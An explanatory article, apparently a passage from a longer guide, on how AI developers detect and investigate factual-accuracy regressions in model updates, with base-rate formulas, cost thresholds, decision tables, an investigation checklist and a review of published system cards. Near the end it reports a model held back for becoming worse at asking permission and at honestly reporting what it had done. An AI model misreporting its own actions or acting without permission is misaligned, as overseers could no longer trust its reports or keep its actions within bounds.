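Anthropic gives several reasons for taking so long to find the faults. Its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they can detect routing faults that tests on separate servers can't.

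Anthropic's April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another decline to three changes in the products around the model, mainly its programming tool, Claude Code. One was a line in the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line four days after introducing it. One drop among many evaluations could be chance, but removing a line from a prompt is so easy that weak evidence was enough to justify it.

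The changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models, so testing Claude only through the API would not have revealed the problem. Factual tests should therefore also run through the product that customers use.

### How often an alarm is real

Let r be the share of updates that truly make the model worse, W the power of the test, and α its false-alarm rate. Then

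$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rW}{rW + (1-r)\,\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, 10% of updates are harmful and the test has 80% power at the 5% level. Per 100 updates, this gives 8 real alarms and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of alarms are real. A stricter threshold of 1% lowers the power to a little under 60%. There are then about 6 real alarms and 0.9 false ones, so about 87% are real, but the test misses about four of the ten harmful updates instead of two.

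| Share of updates that are harmful | Alarms that are real (5% level, 80% power) | Alarms that are real (1% level, 60% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 55% |
| 10% | 64% | 87% |
| 30% | 87% | 96% |

A developer can estimate r from past updates. If a share A of them triggered an alarm, r is about (A − α)/(W − α). With 9 alarms in 50 updates at the 5% level, r is about (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 17%. Fifty updates are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is better than a guess.

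The 64% is an average over strong and weak alarms. If every harmful update causes a drop of the size that the test detects 80% of the time, a measured drop that just reaches the 5% threshold is about 2.7 times as likely after a harmful update as after a harmless one. This raises the odds that the update is harmful from 1:9 to about 2.7:9, or from a probability of 10% to 23%. The probability is 62% for a drop that just reaches the 1% threshold and about 90% for a drop of three standard errors.

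Retesting on new questions after an alarm works better than starting with a stricter threshold. If the developer follows each alarm with a second test of the same size, again at the 5% level, that test confirms on average 6.4 of the 8 real alarms but only about 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones. About 97% of the confirmed alarms are real, and only 12 or 13 updates in 100 need the second test. Reusing the same questions is less effective because the data noise stays the same.

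### The cost of being wrong

Suppose a delay costs D, releasing a harmful update costs M, and the probability that the update is harmful is q. Releasing it costs qM on average, and holding it costs D, so holding is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{D}{M}$$

If a delay costs $100,000 and a released regression costs $400,000, the developer should hold the update when q, the chance that the regression is real, is above 25%. A typical alarm at the 5% level has a 64% chance of being real and would justify a delay, but an alarm that only just reaches the 5% level has a 23% chance and would not.

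M depends on what people use the answers for. A wrong answer to a trivia question does much less harm than one in clinical research can. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) notes that an assistant might state the wrong time window for a patient's visit or leave a required document off a list. Such mistakes can lead to breaches of the trial protocol, billing errors or audit findings.

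A staged release also reduces M. If only 1% of users receive the update in the first week, a regression found that week affects about a hundredth as many people as it would in a full release. This works only if someone checks the model's factual accuracy during that week, since users won't report false answers they believe. Anthropic plans gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that could make Claude less capable.

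D can include harm as well as lost revenue. If the update corrects dangerous medical errors but makes the model slightly worse at history, a delay leaves users with the medical errors for longer.

### Rerun, investigate or block

A rerun may take a few hours, an investigation can take several people a week, and a blocked release affects the whole company, so each step needs its own threshold. The developer also has to choose the smallest drop that matters before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen a drop of 1.9 points could be tempted to set the minimum at 2. Bhardwaj requires both statistical significance and a minimum size before calling a change a regression.

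One way to combine the two is to compare the confidence interval with zero and with the smallest change that matters. Suppose the developer decides that a rise of 2 points in the wrong-answer rate would matter:

| Measured rise (points) | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | Release |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Release, but keep a record |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | Rerun with more questions or answers |
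| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Investigate |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | Block |

In the second row, the rise is probably real but too small to matter. It is still worth recording, because small rises can add up over successive updates. In the third row, the test is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a serious one.

Blocking a release only when the whole interval lies above 2 points would be too lenient, because with the same standard error of about 0.5 points, a true rise of 3 points would meet that condition only about half the time. The developer should therefore hold the release during an investigation and block it if nobody can find a harmless explanation. A company that sells medical advice might go further and release an update only when the whole interval lies below 2 points.

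Complaints and testers' impressions don't fit into the table, but they can justify the first step. If an experienced tester thinks the new version invents more details, a rerun or a small test aimed at that complaint is worth running, even if the scores all look good. OpenAI had that kind of warning before it released GPT-4o, and Anthropic had it in early August.

### The order of checks

An investigation should start with cheap checks and with faults that would make the later ones meaningless.

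1. **Serving faults and settings.** The developer compares the two runs' prompts, reasoning limits, software, servers and grader versions, and then runs the old version again on the same system as the new one. If the old version's score has fallen too, the update is probably not to blame. A mistake in the test setup can survive until after a release. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

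2. **Fresh answers.** Both versions answer the same questions again. If the drop disappears, the first result was probably due to chance variation in the answers.

3. **A second question set.** If the drop appears only on the original questions, they may cover an unusual number of the facts that the model lost. If it appears only on new questions, the original ones may have leaked into training.

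4. **Wrong answers and abstentions.** If wrong answers fell along with accuracy, the model has become more cautious, perhaps too cautious for some customers, but it isn't hallucinating more.

5. **Reading the flips.** People read the questions whose result changed, without knowing which version gave which answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score on a test for hateful content falls from 0.943 to 0.868. When OpenAI investigated, it found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. In a factual test, the reader would look for outdated reference answers and for correct replies that the grader had rejected.

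6. **Finding the checkpoint.** If the drop was sudden, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. With 20 checkpoints this takes about five comparisons. If each has a 95% chance of pointing to the right half, all five will be right only 77% of the time, so each comparison needs a large sample. If the update combined several changes, as GPT-4o's did, the developer may have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time.

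7. **Scoring confident false answers.** The developer takes false answers that appeared after the update, writes an "I don't know" for each, and has the reward model score both. If the false answers score higher, the reward favours guessing and the next update is likely to make the problem worse. When an update introduces a new reward signal, scoring the same pairs with and without that signal shows whether it is responsible.

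The developer can end the investigation early if one cause explains the whole drop. If correcting the reference answers removes only half of the drop, the other half still needs an explanation.

### What developers publish about factual scores

OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe factual results in some detail, but the text of the hallucination sections in the cards for GPT-5.5, the August update of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contains no confidence interval and no limit that would block a release. The Astra card does give 95% intervals for attempts to bypass the model's safety training, and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) counts how many biology evaluations exceed OpenAI's "indicative thresholds".

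A limit on the "hallucination rate" would also need to specify whether it counts false claims or replies that contain errors, because the two measures could lead to different verdicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its replies contained a factual error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. Suppose the share of false claims falls from 5% to 4% while the number of claims per reply rises from 10 to 12.5. If errors are independent, about 40% of replies contain an error both before and after the change.

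According to the same card, the rate of "fabricated facts" appeared to rise on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. OpenAI suspected that removing personal information from the conversations had caused false positives, and released the model with a promise to investigate further. Its explanation may well be right, but under the rules above OpenAI would have investigated before the release.

In August 2026, OpenAI again gave more weight to a trial with users than to an offline test. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI released it because undesirable replies had not increased in online trials. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so a drop there might not show up in ordinary use. But harmful replies on this subject are presumably rare, so only a very large trial could rule out an increase. OpenAI doesn't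 state in the card how large an increase the trials could have detected.

Anthropic reports wrong answers and "unsure" answers separately, which makes it easier to tell a loss of knowledge from a change in caution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions in a 12-language test and unsure on 55.2%.

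In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had become worse at asking for permission and at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. False reports about its own actions are close to hallucination, but the reported reasons didn't include its scores on factual questions.

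A month later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, that was meant to make replies shorter and less flattering (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026). OpenAI reported higher factual error rates on all six of its measures than for the version released three weeks earlier, but lower rates than for the August model, so whether the update counts as a regression depends on the baseline. OpenAI has not explained whether reinforcement learning caused the change.

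The six measures are probably related, so the fact that all six rose is weaker evidence than it seems. In August, OpenAI used three sets of prompts and, for each, counted both false claims and replies containing an error. If the October measures are the same, and the two measures on each set always move together, the chance that all six would rise without any real change is 1 in 8. The size of the rises would settle whether the change is real, but according to Infobae, OpenAI shows them only in a chart, without figures in the text.
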